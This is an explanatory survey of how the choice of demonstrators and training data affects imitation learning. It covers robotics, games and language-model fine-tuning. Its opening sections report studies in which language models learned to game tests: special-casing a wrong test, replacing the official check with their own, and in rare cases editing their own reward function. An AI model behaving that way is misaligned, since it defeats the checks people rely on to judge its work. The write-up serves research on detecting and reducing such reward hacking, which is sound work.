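The simplest remedy Khalifa and colleagues tried was to remove every exploit from the traces and train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest. After the same reinforcement learning, the model almost never used exploits and solved about 78% of problems honestly, the best result of any remedy they tried. This is also the strongest evidence that the exploits in the traces caused the model's exploiting, because imitating o4-mini's honest solutions didn't lead to it.

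The comparison covered only one model, which hadn't found the exploit by itself. A clean dataset offers less protection to a model that finds exploits by itself, as two of the eight models did.

Another remedy left the exploits in the traces and penalised them during reinforcement learning:

| Result of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 1 |
| Passes the test with an exploit | 1 − p |
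| Fails the test | 0 |

Here p is the size of the penalty, and the researchers tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All three reduced exploits to below 20% of responses while the model kept improving at the real task. Larger penalties worked better.

Even with the largest penalty, an exploit got a reward of 0.25, which is more than the model got for failing honestly. An exploit therefore had a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the model's chance of solving the problem was below 25%. With a penalty of 0.25, the threshold was 75%, which probably helps explain why the small penalty was less effective.

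The penalty on Countdown also reduced exploits on other tasks. On HumanEval, exploits fell from 38% of passing solutions to 15% as the penalty increased, still well above the original 3%.

A strict warning against tampering with the test suppressed exploits, but the model also stopped solving any problems. With a milder warning, it solved about 40%. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model to use the exploit during training and leaving out that instruction afterwards. The model then almost never used the exploit, but it solved fewer problems than it did with penalties or clean data.

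Cleaning the data requires someone to check the answers once, before training starts, while applying a penalty requires a detector to examine every attempt during training. In Countdown, unlike in most jobs, the detector can be simple, because every exploit involves changing something the model should have left alone, and comparing the files with the originals reveals the change.

### When every final answer is acceptable

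A model can learn to cheat from data that contains no successful exploits. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), by LessWrong users ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, describes an experiment with programming problems that each came with several tests, one of them wrong. A correct program would fail the wrong test, so to pass them all, a model had to write special code for that case, which the researchers counted as an exploit.

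The researchers first told OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to make sure it passed the tests, even if that meant writing special code. With this instruction, 28% of its responses were exploits. They then sampled ten responses per problem to find honest ones, removed any remaining exploits, and checked the results with an AI judge and by hand. This left 146 examples, all with acceptable final programs.

Finally, they trained models on these examples without the instruction that had encouraged cheating. GPT-4o-mini then used exploits significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction in place during training, it used them less often than before.

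The results for other models depended on how often they used exploits before training. GPT-4o also used exploits more often after training without the instruction, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, used them less often. In every model, though, the rate was higher than after training with the instruction kept in.

According to the researchers, this happens because training also reinforces the reasoning that comes before an answer. Half of the responses mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. One GPT-4o-mini response identified a wrong test, discussed a workaround that would satisfy it, and then gave the correct program anyway. The filter keeps this example because the program doesn't use the workaround. But cloning raises the probability of every word in the response, including those about the workaround,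 and because the instruction has been removed, the model learns to produce them without encouragement.

A small calculation shows how this could raise exploitation in one model and lower it in another. Suppose a model uses an exploit only after considering one. Then

share of exploits = share of responses that consider one × share of those that go through with it

Training on the filtered examples should raise the first number, because many of them discuss the tests. It should lower the second, because none of them goes through with an exploit. With made-up figures:

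| Model | Considers an exploit | Goes through with it | Exploits overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely considers exploits, before training | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| The same model, after training | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Often considers exploits, before training | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| The same model, after training | 95% | 20% | 19% |

A model that already considers exploits most of the time has little left to learn about finding them, so it mainly learns to resist them. This fits the fall in GPT-4.1, but the experiment didn't separately measure how often the model considered exploits and how often it resisted them.

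Models can also pass on habits through subtle patterns in their writing that have no visible connection to the habit, apparently most easily to copies of themselves. This may account for part of the effect, and might explain why it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the examples. It can't easily explain the whole result, because every other model also used more exploits when trained without the instruction than when trained with it.

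### How far to trust the perfect-labels result

The experiment used only 146 examples and one kind of programming task, plus a multiple-choice version of it. Training on the final programs without the reasoning would show more directly whether the reasoning causes the effect.

One of its more striking comparisons is less fair than it looks. Training on purely honest answers, without the instruction to cheat, produced nearly as many exploits as normal training on answers that were all exploits. But the normal training kept that instruction, and a model trained that way can learn to cheat when told to without necessarily learning to cheat otherwise.

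It's also unusual to ask for cheating and then delete the request before training. In their LessWrong post, ariana_azarbal and colleagues write that this procedure is almost certainly not why leading models use exploits today. But OpenAI reports that several leading models, at intermediate stages of training, produced similar reasoning without special prompting, explicitly considering what their grader would reward. A company that collected only the successful answers from such a model could collect this reasoning along with them.

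Some related evidence suggests that a model can learn about cheating without seeing it done. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models on invented documents that discussed exploits but contained no demonstrations. One set described a version of its model Claude that never uses exploits, and another described a version that often does. Such documents can raise or lower a model's use of exploits.

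How a model arrives at a high-scoring answer may also matter. McKee-Reid (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, let GPT-4o-mini reflect on feedback and try again, then trained it on the answers that earned the most reward. This may have made the model more likely to learn exploits than generating the answers in the usual way. In very rare cases, the model edited its own reward function.

With human demonstrators, a bonus for speed could act like the deleted instruction. Drivers under pressure to finish early may consider rolling through every stop sign, and brake late even when they do stop. A recording of that drive contains the late braking but not the bonus. A van trained to imitate the recording might become more likely to roll through stop signs, but that is a guess, since no written reasoning connects the two habits. The risk seems more direct with contractors who write out how they reached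 an answer.

### Attempts that remain after the exploits are gone

In the third experiment, a model learned from its own attempts. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems. A loophole let the model replace the official check with one of its own. Without any safeguard, the model learned to exploit the loophole in every run.

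The researchers then used the correct tests to identify every confirmed exploit and excluded it from training, a method called screening. An excluded response makes the exploit neither more nor less likely. Exploits still came to outnumber correct solutions in four of ten runs.

A response counted as an exploit only if it passed the model's own check and failed the real one. The data therefore still included responses in which the model replaced the check but failed its own version, and responses in which it replaced the check and also solved the problem correctly. The second kind earned the full reward, so training reinforced replacing the check along with solving the problem.

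Screening can even make the habit look useful. Suppose the model gives 1,000 responses and solves a fifth of the problems whether or not it replaces the check:

| | Responses | Correct | Left after screening | Correct among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the check | 100 | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| Leaves the check alone | 900 | 180 | 900 | 20% |

In this example, screening removes 70 exploits and leaves ten failed attempts. Among the remaining responses, those that replace the check are correct more than three times as often as those that don't, even though replacing it doesn't help solve the problems. Paster and colleagues' filter similarly made a losing gamble look safe by removing the episodes in which it lost. Once the habit spreads, the model will also replace the check on problems it can't solve, and any of those responses that passes the model's own check is an exploit.

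An earlier post by the same researchers, *Steering RL Training* (2025), had made screening look much safer. With perfect detection, screened models used exploits in 0.9% of their responses, compared with about 79% for models without a safeguard. Penalties reduced this to about zero. The post reported that attempts to replace the check persisted and grew under screening, but it covered only three runs of 200 steps per method. The later experiment used ten runs of 400 steps, which gave a rare and slow failure more chances to appear.

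Penalties worked better because they made the exploit less likely, and apparently attempts at it too, but they still depend on good detection. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled 10% of responses, penalised models used exploits about 15% of the time on average, and in one of the three runs the model learned the exploit outright. Less accurate labels also made the models worse at programming, probably because the penalty sometimes applied to honest solutions.

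### Choosing what to filter and what to penalise

Filtering by outcome, which removes responses with bad results, worked in Countdown when the filter checked true success but failed when it checked only the score. For the delivery company, the equivalent of the better filter might be to drop every driver who caused an accident. That would still leave most of the drivers who roll through stop signs, because most rolling stops don't cause accidents. Like the correct programs that came with a replaced check, these drivers get good results despite a dangerous habit.

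Filtering by method removes every instance of a habit, whatever the outcome. The company would cut every rolling stop from its recordings, including those on empty roads. Wong and colleagues came closer to this in their later tests, where they paired screening with a more sensitive monitor to remove many attempts as well as confirmed exploits. Such a filter also discards innocent work. In the perfect-labels experiment, removing every response that mentioned a test would have halved the data, and many of those responses were harmless. Someone must also know in advance which methods to look for.

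Unlike either filter, a penalty can teach the system that an action is wrong. Behavioural cloning can't do this because it only copies examples. Penalties need a stage in which the system acts for itself and a detector catches its misbehaviour. For a van, that stage would have to be in a simulator.

Filtering by method is therefore the stronger protection if cloning is the only training. If reinforcement learning follows, the company also needs penalties, because the van could find the exploit without a demonstration, as R2D3 did with the door sensor.

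## When the expert knows or can do more than the learner

The third step in the case for top performers is that the learner can reproduce their behaviour. This fails when the behaviour depends on something the learner lacks, such as practice at getting out of difficult situations, knowledge of the task or physical control. A demonstrator can then be the wrong one to copy, even if they are skilled, use no exploits and pursue exactly the intended goal.

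### Mistakes that experts don't make

Suppose a van trained on an excellent driver's recordings drifts half a metre towards the kerb. The driver never drifted, so the recordings contain no example of steering back. The van's next action is therefore less reliable, and may take it further from the situations in the recordings. Researchers call this compounding error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard calculation. Let T be the number of decisions in a run, and let ε be the chance that the policy picks a wrong action in a situation the expert would meet. If the policy never recovers, a mistake at the first step can spoil all T steps, a mistake at the second can spoil T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is then at most

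ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ ε × T² / 2

If the policy recovers, and each mistake spoils only u steps, the total is at most u × T × ε. With 1,000 decisions and one mistake in 10,000, a van that needs five steps to recover has 0.5 bad steps per drive on average, while one that never recovers can have about 50. For a drive twice as long, the figures are 1 and 200. (For the van that recovers, ε has to be its error rate in the situations it gets into itself, which may be higher.)

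More recordings of the same expert don't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple program to steer a kart around a track floating in space by copying a person's driving. The program kept falling off however many laps it learned from, because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to get back to the middle of the track.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

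1. Clone the expert's recordings.
2. Let the cloned policy run, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

After five rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. The researchers also tried DAgger on a version of Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a policy cloned from it often got stuck against one. With DAgger, the policy reached those spots during training and learned to get past them.

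### Does the error really grow with T²?

The T² calculation takes ε as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) examined how ε depends on training and found that ordinary cloning is less fragile than the calculation suggests.

They analyse the logarithmic loss, the cloning loss used throughout these examples. Minimising it on n demonstrations limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert at any point in a run to roughly C/n, where C depends on how many different policies the learner has to choose between. If C is 10 and n is 1,000, at most about 1% of runs contain a departure. A departure can spoil at most T steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most about C × T / n, which grows in proportion to T rather than T².

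The proof depends on the fact that the learner's run looks just like one of the expert's until the learner first departs from what the expert would do. A policy that rarely departs from the expert on the expert's runs will therefore rarely depart on its own runs, and what it would do after a departure matters much less.

The result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner can represent the expert's policy, and that C does not grow with T. The last assumption usually holds if the learner uses one network for every step. Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove that no method that consults the expert during training, including DAgger, can improve on cloning in every case.

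A company that clones its 50 fastest drivers may not meet the first condition. If the drivers handle the same junction differently, their combined data looks like the work of one driver who acts partly at random. For such an expert, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² again, and asking the expert for corrections doesn't remove this worst case. The number goes back to growing with T if no single action affects the final result much.

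Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and cloning did no worse on longer runs. It did do worse with longer sequences in a task where the learner had to close brackets in the right order. Longer sequences require a more complicated policy there, so C grows with T.

A policy that chooses between four buttons can match the expert's choice exactly, but a policy that sets a steering angle can only come close. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the run. An error that grew by 1% per step would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps. Exponential growth can happen even when disturbances to the system normally die away and the expert's actions are smooth and predictable. A training method can't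 avoid it if the method has only the expert's recordings and produces an equally smooth and predictable policy.

These are worst cases, and the walking figure shows that continuous control doesn't always go wrong like this. Simchowitz and colleagues also find ways round the problem. The policy can commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or use a more elaborate kind of randomness. Ordinary cloning also works if the expert's runs are sufficiently spread out, but a driver who follows the same perfect line every day provides the narrow data that makes cloning risky. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both action chunking and the use of more spread-out expert data.

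### Recording the recoveries

Robotics researchers have found the same shortage of recoveries in practice. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *RaC* that even with more than 5,000 demonstrations, the best specialised policies got a T-shirt onto a hanger only about 75% of the time. They also found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations.

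Their method starts with a policy cloned from clean demonstrations. A person watches the robot and takes over when it seems about to fail, first moving it back to a familiar position and then completing that part of the task. The episode ends there. The researchers add these recordings to the data and train with the same imitation objective.

Moving back undoes some progress, so it looks like poor work when judged alone, but it lets the robot try again. If each attempt works 60% of the time and the robot can always reset, it succeeds within three attempts about 94% of the time. Moving back is also often much easier than the task itself, because the robot can return to many acceptable positions, while a shirt hangs properly in only a few ways.

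Hu and colleagues tested this on hanging shirts, sealing airtight lids, packing takeaway boxes and a simulated assembly task. Their policies beat the previous best results with a tenth of the data-collection time, and their success rate rose with the number of recovery moves they made.

Selecting by score makes recoveries even rarer. When a driver misses a turning, stops safely and finds another way, the episode takes longer, so it ranks lower on speed. A company that keeps only the fastest 5% of shifts may discard most of its examples of good drivers dealing with trouble. Ranking drivers instead of shifts would keep more of these examples.

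### Blindfolded experts

An expert who already knows the answer doesn't demonstrate how to find it. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti et al., 2025) tested whether hiding part of the task from the demonstrators would make their behaviour more useful to copy.

In their main experiment, a person steered a robot arm to fit a peg into a matching hole. The pegs came in ten shapes, including a square, a star and an ellipse. Each attempt began 10 centimetres above the hole, with the peg turned to a random angle. Ordinary operators watched through cameras on the robot's wrist and could see how the hole was turned. For "blindfolded" operators, software covered the hole in the live video, so they had to search for it by trying different positions and angles.

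The blindfold affected only the operator. The recordings kept the full images, and the researchers trained both policies in the same way, giving each a memory so that it could use earlier attempts. Any difference between the two policies therefore came from how the operators behaved.

The blindfolded operators were slower and explored more. They averaged 74 to 194 steps depending on the shape, compared with 61 to 97 for operators who could see the hole. The blindfolded operators also turned the peg through nearly twice the angle.

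In one set of tests, the researchers trained policies on the square and the star, then tried them on two new shapes. Besides masking the hole, they tried adding different amounts of random noise to the whole picture:

| What the operator saw | Operator's success | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Light noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
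| Medium noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The policies cloned from ordinary operators usually failed on the new shapes, while those cloned from operators who couldn't see the hole almost always succeeded. The robot made only about 24 attempts per shape, but the gap is too large to plausibly be chance. Masking the hole also helped on the training shapes, perhaps because an operator who can't rely on sight has to use movements that still work when the lighting changes or the arm is slightly out of position.

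Hiding too much from the operators did harm. With heavy noise, they failed in 42% of attempts, and the policy cloned from them did worse on the training shapes than one cloned from ordinary operators. On new shapes, the first policy did about the same as the second on the plus and clearly better on the ellipse.

### More data, or different data?

Blindfolded operators take more steps, so their recordings contain more data. Zisselman and colleagues checked whether this explained the benefit, using a computer game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Volunteers played each maze with the full map visible and again with everything hidden except the mouse's immediate surroundings. The policies always saw the full map. The researchers trained them on 100 mazes and tested them on new ones:

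| Demonstrators | Runs | Total steps | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the whole maze | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Saw the whole maze, extra runs | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Saw only their surroundings | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

Doubling the ordinary data hardly helped, so the number of steps can't be the main explanation. A policy from an earlier study scored 4.46 after training on a million steps played by an expert AI.

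The comparison doesn't show why exploration helps. One possibility is that players who could see the map went straight to the cheese, so their clones memorised routes instead of learning to search. Another is that players who couldn't see the map went into dead ends and came back out, which gave their clones more examples of recovering from a wrong turn. Both effects probably contribute.

The peg results also have a weakness that the maze results don't, because the researchers operated the robot themselves and knew what they hoped to find. The maze players were 20 volunteers who each played both versions.

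### Why hiding information can help

Zisselman and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a cloned policy falls short of the best possible one, averaged over all tasks, including new ones. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is proportional to

expert's errors + training errors + √(I/m) + 1/n

Here m is the number of different tasks in the training data, such as mazes or peg shapes, and n is the number of demonstrations of each. I measures how much task-specific information the demonstrator's actions rely on. A player who sees the whole map can take a route that suits only that maze, so I is large. I is smaller for a player who follows the walls until the cheese comes into view, because that player behaves similarly in every maze.

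To halve the third term, the designer has to quadruple the number of tasks or cut I to a quarter, because of the square root. For example, √(I/m) is about 0.45 with 20 tasks if the expert relies on 4 bits of information about each one, but with only five tasks if the expert relies on 1 bit. More demonstrations of the same tasks reduce only the last term, which fits the small improvement from the extra runs in the maze game.

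A blindfold can hide so much that the demonstrator can no longer do the task. The first term, the expert's errors, then rises and may outweigh the reduction in I. A blindfold can also make the demonstrator search slowly instead of taking a direct route, which counts as an error if speed matters but not if only success does.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. The proof assumes a finite set of possible actions, so it doesn't strictly cover a robot arm that can move by any amount. It also gives only an upper limit on the shortfall, so the actual shortfall may be smaller.

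For the delivery company, this suggests that the fastest driver on a familiar route may be a poor model for a van that will work in other districts. That driver goes straight to the right entrance without looking for it. A competent driver who is new to the route has to read signs and building numbers, which a van could also do elsewhere. Ranking drivers by parcels per hour would favour the one who knows the route. No one has run this comparison, and the company would still have to choose what information to hide from its drivers. Zisselman and colleagues say that the right information to hide differs between tasks, and they have no general method for identifying it.

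### Answers the model couldn't have known

Language models have a similar problem with facts. A specialist's example answer may contain details that the model never learned from its original training text, but cloning still trains the model to produce them.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest that a model trained on questions it can't answer learns to make a "blind guess". Suppose the training data includes many multiple-choice questions that the model can't answer, with the correct letters spread evenly from A to D. The model minimises its loss on these questions by giving each letter a probability of 25%. Any probability it gave to "I don't know" would leave less for the letters and raise the loss. Training therefore discourages the model from admitting ignorance, even though every answer in the data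 is correct.

To test this, they changed the answers for only the unfamiliar questions, so that half were B and half were C. On new unfamiliar questions, the trained model shifted towards B and C. On familiar questions, it still favoured the correct letter.

In a second test, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they spread the same number of "I don't know" labels randomly across all the questions, the model gave the reply whether or not it could answer. Apparently, the model learns when to give that reply only if training pairs it with questions the model can't answer.

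Rewards can also encourage guessing. In one reinforcement learning test, a correct answer earned 2 points, and a wrong answer or a refusal lost 3. A random guess among four letters was then worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than the −3 for refusing, so the model learned to guess. When refusing lost no points, it learned to refuse.

### Does new knowledge damage old knowledge?

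In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to the facts a model already knew when it is fine-tuned on new ones. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

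The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. Harm appeared with longer training. When a model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on test questions fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% at the end. On questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning, its accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%.

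Removing the unknown facts from the training data prevented most of the damage. But accuracy was higher after training on facts that the model sometimes got right (43.6%) than after training on the easiest facts, which it always got right (40.5%).

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that much of the damage has a cause other than models learning to guess, although the earlier results seemed to support that explanation. They taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. If the damage came from learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds of name should have caused it equally.

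Learning a million invented facts with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while learning a million facts with random codes lowered it by no more than 4. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily as the names became more like real ones. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece apparently disturbs what the model has stored about similar names, such as Milan.

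The two explanations cover different errors, so both may be right. Kaplan and colleagues counted questions that the model had previously answered correctly. The blind-guess account is mainly about questions the model could never answer, which their experiment doesn't test.

Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model when its predictions moved away from those of an earlier copy. This reduced the loss of old knowledge from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. A company that wants its model to absorb a specialist's knowledge can avoid much of this loss, but it may still need separate training to stop the model from guessing about everything else.

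### Fitting the answer to the learner

Another approach is to change the expert's answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares ways of rewriting training answers so that they contain only what the model already knows. The largest improvement came from checking, before fine-tuning, which claims the model could consistently recall, and rewriting the answers to include only those. The checks are resource-intensive, and a model trained this way doesn't learn the expert's extra facts.

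Designers can also teach the model to decline questions it lacks the knowledge to answer. The "I don't know" labels have to come from testing each model because, as *KARL* (2026) points out, different models have different knowledge. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) warns that this kind of training can leave a model refusing questions it could answer, or still making things up.

How good an expert answer is as training data therefore depends partly on the model being trained. An answer that a panel of doctors would rank first may teach one model medicine but teach another to invent plausible details. A company that pays specialists for example answers can't tell from the answers alone which effect they will have.

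Medicine also shows that data containing only experts' conclusions leaves out part of their expertise. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a major American hospital as they evaluated five machine-learning tools. All five were highly accurate when measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations in practice. The labels recorded the experts' conclusions, which were often uncertain, but not the practical methods experts use to handle that uncertainty in their daily work. For example, a doctor who is unsure about a scan may look at older ones or talk to a colleague.

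This makes the tools' accuracy figures less reassuring than they look. If the same kind of label is used for both training and testing, a tool can reproduce the experts' uncertain judgements and still score highly. Choosing more eminent experts may improve the labels, but it doesn't add the missing steps.

### When the learner isn't able enough

Some expert behaviour is beyond the learner's ability, even with plenty of examples and all the relevant facts. This can be hard to notice, because the learner may match the expert under easy conditions and fall behind under harder ones.

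In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) describe a simulated humanoid robot that had to pick up a small parcel, turn it and slide it into a compartment. The expert was a hand-written program, and the learner trained on 297 of the program's successful runs, at speeds from half to twice normal speed. Both controlled the same arm and hand.

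At normal speed, the expert and the learner each succeeded in all 100 trials. At double speed, which was within the range of the demonstrations, the expert succeeded in 84 and the learner in 53. In most of the learner's failures, the parcel was misaligned when it reached the compartment.

The problem began earlier, with the grip. In a separate test, either the expert or the learner picked up the parcel, and the movements for the rest of the task were identical. The robot completed 95% of the runs that began with the expert's grip and 64% of those that began with the learner's, although the parcel never slipped from the learner's grip on the way. A success rate measured at normal speed didn't reveal this difference. The expert and the learner also worked from different information, so ability may not explain the whole gap.

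Selecting the fastest demonstrations could make such a gap matter more by pushing the learner towards the conditions where it is weakest. But concentrating on fast runs might also give the learner more practice at them. Enwerem and colleagues didn't compare these two effects.

A less capable learner may need a different method from the expert's. An expert driver might reverse into a tight loading bay in one movement. A self-driving van that can't judge the curve as well could still get in by stopping, pulling forward and straightening up, but the expert's recordings never show that. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem of this kind, in which the expert's first action is very hard to copy but any mistake is easy to fix at the second step. A learner that can ask for corrections solves it after a few attempts, while one that has only the recordings needs more of them as the first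 action becomes more complicated.

The same issue arises when developers train a small language model on the output of a larger one. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 models as sources of training answers for five others. Larger and stronger models were not necessarily better teachers, and the usual measures of answer quality predicted the results poorly because they did not account for how well the teacher suited the student.

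Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found much the same with reasoning in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. Models with up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) didn't consistently benefit from training on long worked solutions or on solutions from larger models. They did better with shorter, simpler ones. Mixing long and short solutions, or solutions from larger and smaller models, worked better than using either kind alone.

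A designer can check for this directly by training small trial versions of the learner, each on a different demonstrator's data, and comparing their performance on new tasks. This takes more work than ranking the demonstrators by their own scores, but it measures how well the learner can learn from each demonstrator.

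## Expert against average demonstrators in games and robotics

Several studies have trained the same learner on recordings of better and worse demonstrators. The better demonstrators usually provide better training data, but it's hard to tell why, because selecting more strictly for skill changes several things at once. It raises the average skill in the recordings and leaves the learner with less data. It may also change how similarly the demonstrators act in the same situation (consistency) and the range of situations the recordings include (coverage). Most of these studies tested the learner only on the task it had trained on, so their results are weak evidence of how it would perform in new situations.

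### Giving up quantity for quality

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, prove a limit on how far a cloned policy falls short of the best possible one. Leaving out logarithms, it has roughly this form:

policy's shortfall ≤ demonstrators' own shortfall + K / amount of data

K is larger for tasks with more kinds of situations and longer runs. A stricter filter reduces the demonstrators' shortfall, but it also leaves less data to divide K by.

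Suppose the average recorded game is 20 points below perfect play, the top 25% of games are 10 points below, and the top 5% are 5 points below. If K is 2,000 and the amount of data is the number of games, the limits are:

| Games kept | Limit with 1,000 games recorded | Limit with 10,000 games recorded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22 | 20.2 |
| Top 25% | 18 | 10.8 |
| Top 5% | 45 | 9 |

The top 25% is the best choice in the smaller collection, and the top 5% is best in the larger one. The proof covers a simple learner that acts at random in any situation missing from its data, whereas a neural network can often treat similar situations alike. Still, the result is a good reason not to expect one selection fraction to suit every task.

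### Five Atari games

For *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*, Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) put five Atari games on a website and recorded whoever came to play. They collected 2,367 games, about 45 hours of play, from people of very different ability. In Q\*bert, for example, scores ranged from 25 to 41,425.

The researchers ranked the games by final score and trained a network on all of them, then on the top 50%, 25% and 5%. The network didn't purely clone the players. It used the recorded rewards to estimate how many points each action would lead to, while an extra term in the loss favoured the actions that players had chosen. Each trained network then played 100 games, with these average scores:

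| Training data | Space Invaders | Q\*bert | Ms. Pac-Man | Video Pinball | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 125 | 146 | 250 | 8,823 | 7 |
| Top 50% | 90 | 127 | 308 | 11,216 | 4 |
| Top 25% | 127 | 179 | 271 | 24,351 | 22 |
| Top 5% | 144 | 545 | 418 | 17,775 | 36 |
| No training (random play) | 156 | 162 | 211 | 30,368 | 0 |

In all five games, training on the top 5% of the data gave a higher score than training on all of it. Kurin and colleagues conclude that performance improves as the filter gets stricter. The overall trend supports this, but scores did not rise steadily in any game, and Video Pinball peaked at the top 25%. In Space Invaders, the difference between scores of 125 and 144 could easily be due to chance.

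Random play also beat every trained network in Space Invaders and Video Pinball, and two of the four in Q\*bert. Comparing two networks that both play worse than random isn't very informative about expert data. The rise from 146 to 545 in Q\*bert is much clearer, although 545 is still a tiny fraction of what the best players scored.

The filter ranked single games, so it selected lucky games as well as skilled players. It may also have improved coverage of the later parts of games, because the website saved a game when the player closed the browser tab, and some low-scoring recordings may show only the opening of an abandoned game. The networks played the same five games they had trained on, so the test didn't measure generalisation to other games.

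### The same games with pure cloning

Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, repeated the comparison using ordinary behavioural cloning and a larger version of the dataset. Their network took one screen image at a time as input and predicted which buttons the player was pressing. They reported scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the average of the top 5% of human games.

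In Q\*bert, the policy cloned from all the recorded games was barely better than random, while the one cloned from the top 5% scored above 20%. In Ms. Pac-Man, every policy stayed below 5%, and the differences between filters were small compared with the variation between training runs. In Video Pinball, cloning did no better than random play.

The top 5% of games contained more than 5% of the data, because good players last longer. In Q\*bert, 57 of the 1,136 games supplied 18% of the recorded frames. In the other four games, the top 5% supplied about 10% to 14%. The strictest filter therefore discarded less data than its name suggests, especially in Q\*bert, where it helped most.

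Kanervisto and colleagues also tried much stricter filters. In Ms. Pac-Man, a policy cloned from only the two best games scored 515, compared with 774 for one cloned from a hundred times as much data. In Space Invaders, a policy cloned from the two best games scored 193 and one cloned from the full dataset scored 190. Random play scores 159, so neither policy had learned much, and the result is not strong evidence for quality over quantity. In Q\*bert, scores fell sharply when the researchers kept less than the top 5%.

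Players take a moment to react, so a recording pairs each button press with a later image than the one that prompted it. Moving every action five frames (about 83 milliseconds) earlier raised scores in three of the five games. With that correction, the policy cloned from the top 5% in Q\*bert reached about 41% of the human level.

A second dataset, Atari-HEAD, contained 20 generally higher-scoring playthroughs of each game, and cloning from it greatly improved the result in Space Invaders. But Atari-HEAD paused the game until the player acted, which reduced the timing problem, so its advantage may come partly from cleaner recordings. All of these tests again used the games in the training data.

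### Three perfect players, three different results

The cleanest comparison in the same study comes from the first-person game Doom. In one task, the player constantly loses health and must collect medical kits in a small maze to survive for up to a minute. Three people each recorded 20 games and got the highest possible score every time, so their recordings were about equal in score and length.

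These three human players each scored about 21 points, but the policies cloned from them averaged between 4 and 11, depending on the player. Random play scored about 3. Ranking the players by score would therefore not have predicted whose play produced the best clone.

Kanervisto and colleagues think the players' different styles caused this, but they didn't identify what made one style easier to learn. Perhaps one player turned towards kits they remembered but couldn't see. A network that sees only the current image couldn't predict those turns. The players' reaction times may also have differed.

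One player's data produced a slightly better policy than all three players' data together, despite being only a third as much. But in a second Doom task, Deathmatch, the policy cloned from all three players beat the policies cloned from each of them alone. Deathmatch placed the player in a room with a variety of weapons and enemies that appeared at random. The researchers suggest that a more varied task benefits from more data, which fits the larger K in the formula above. They didn't compare equal amounts of data from one player and from three, so the benefit could come from quantity, variety between players, or both. Both tests used the same Doom task as the recordings.

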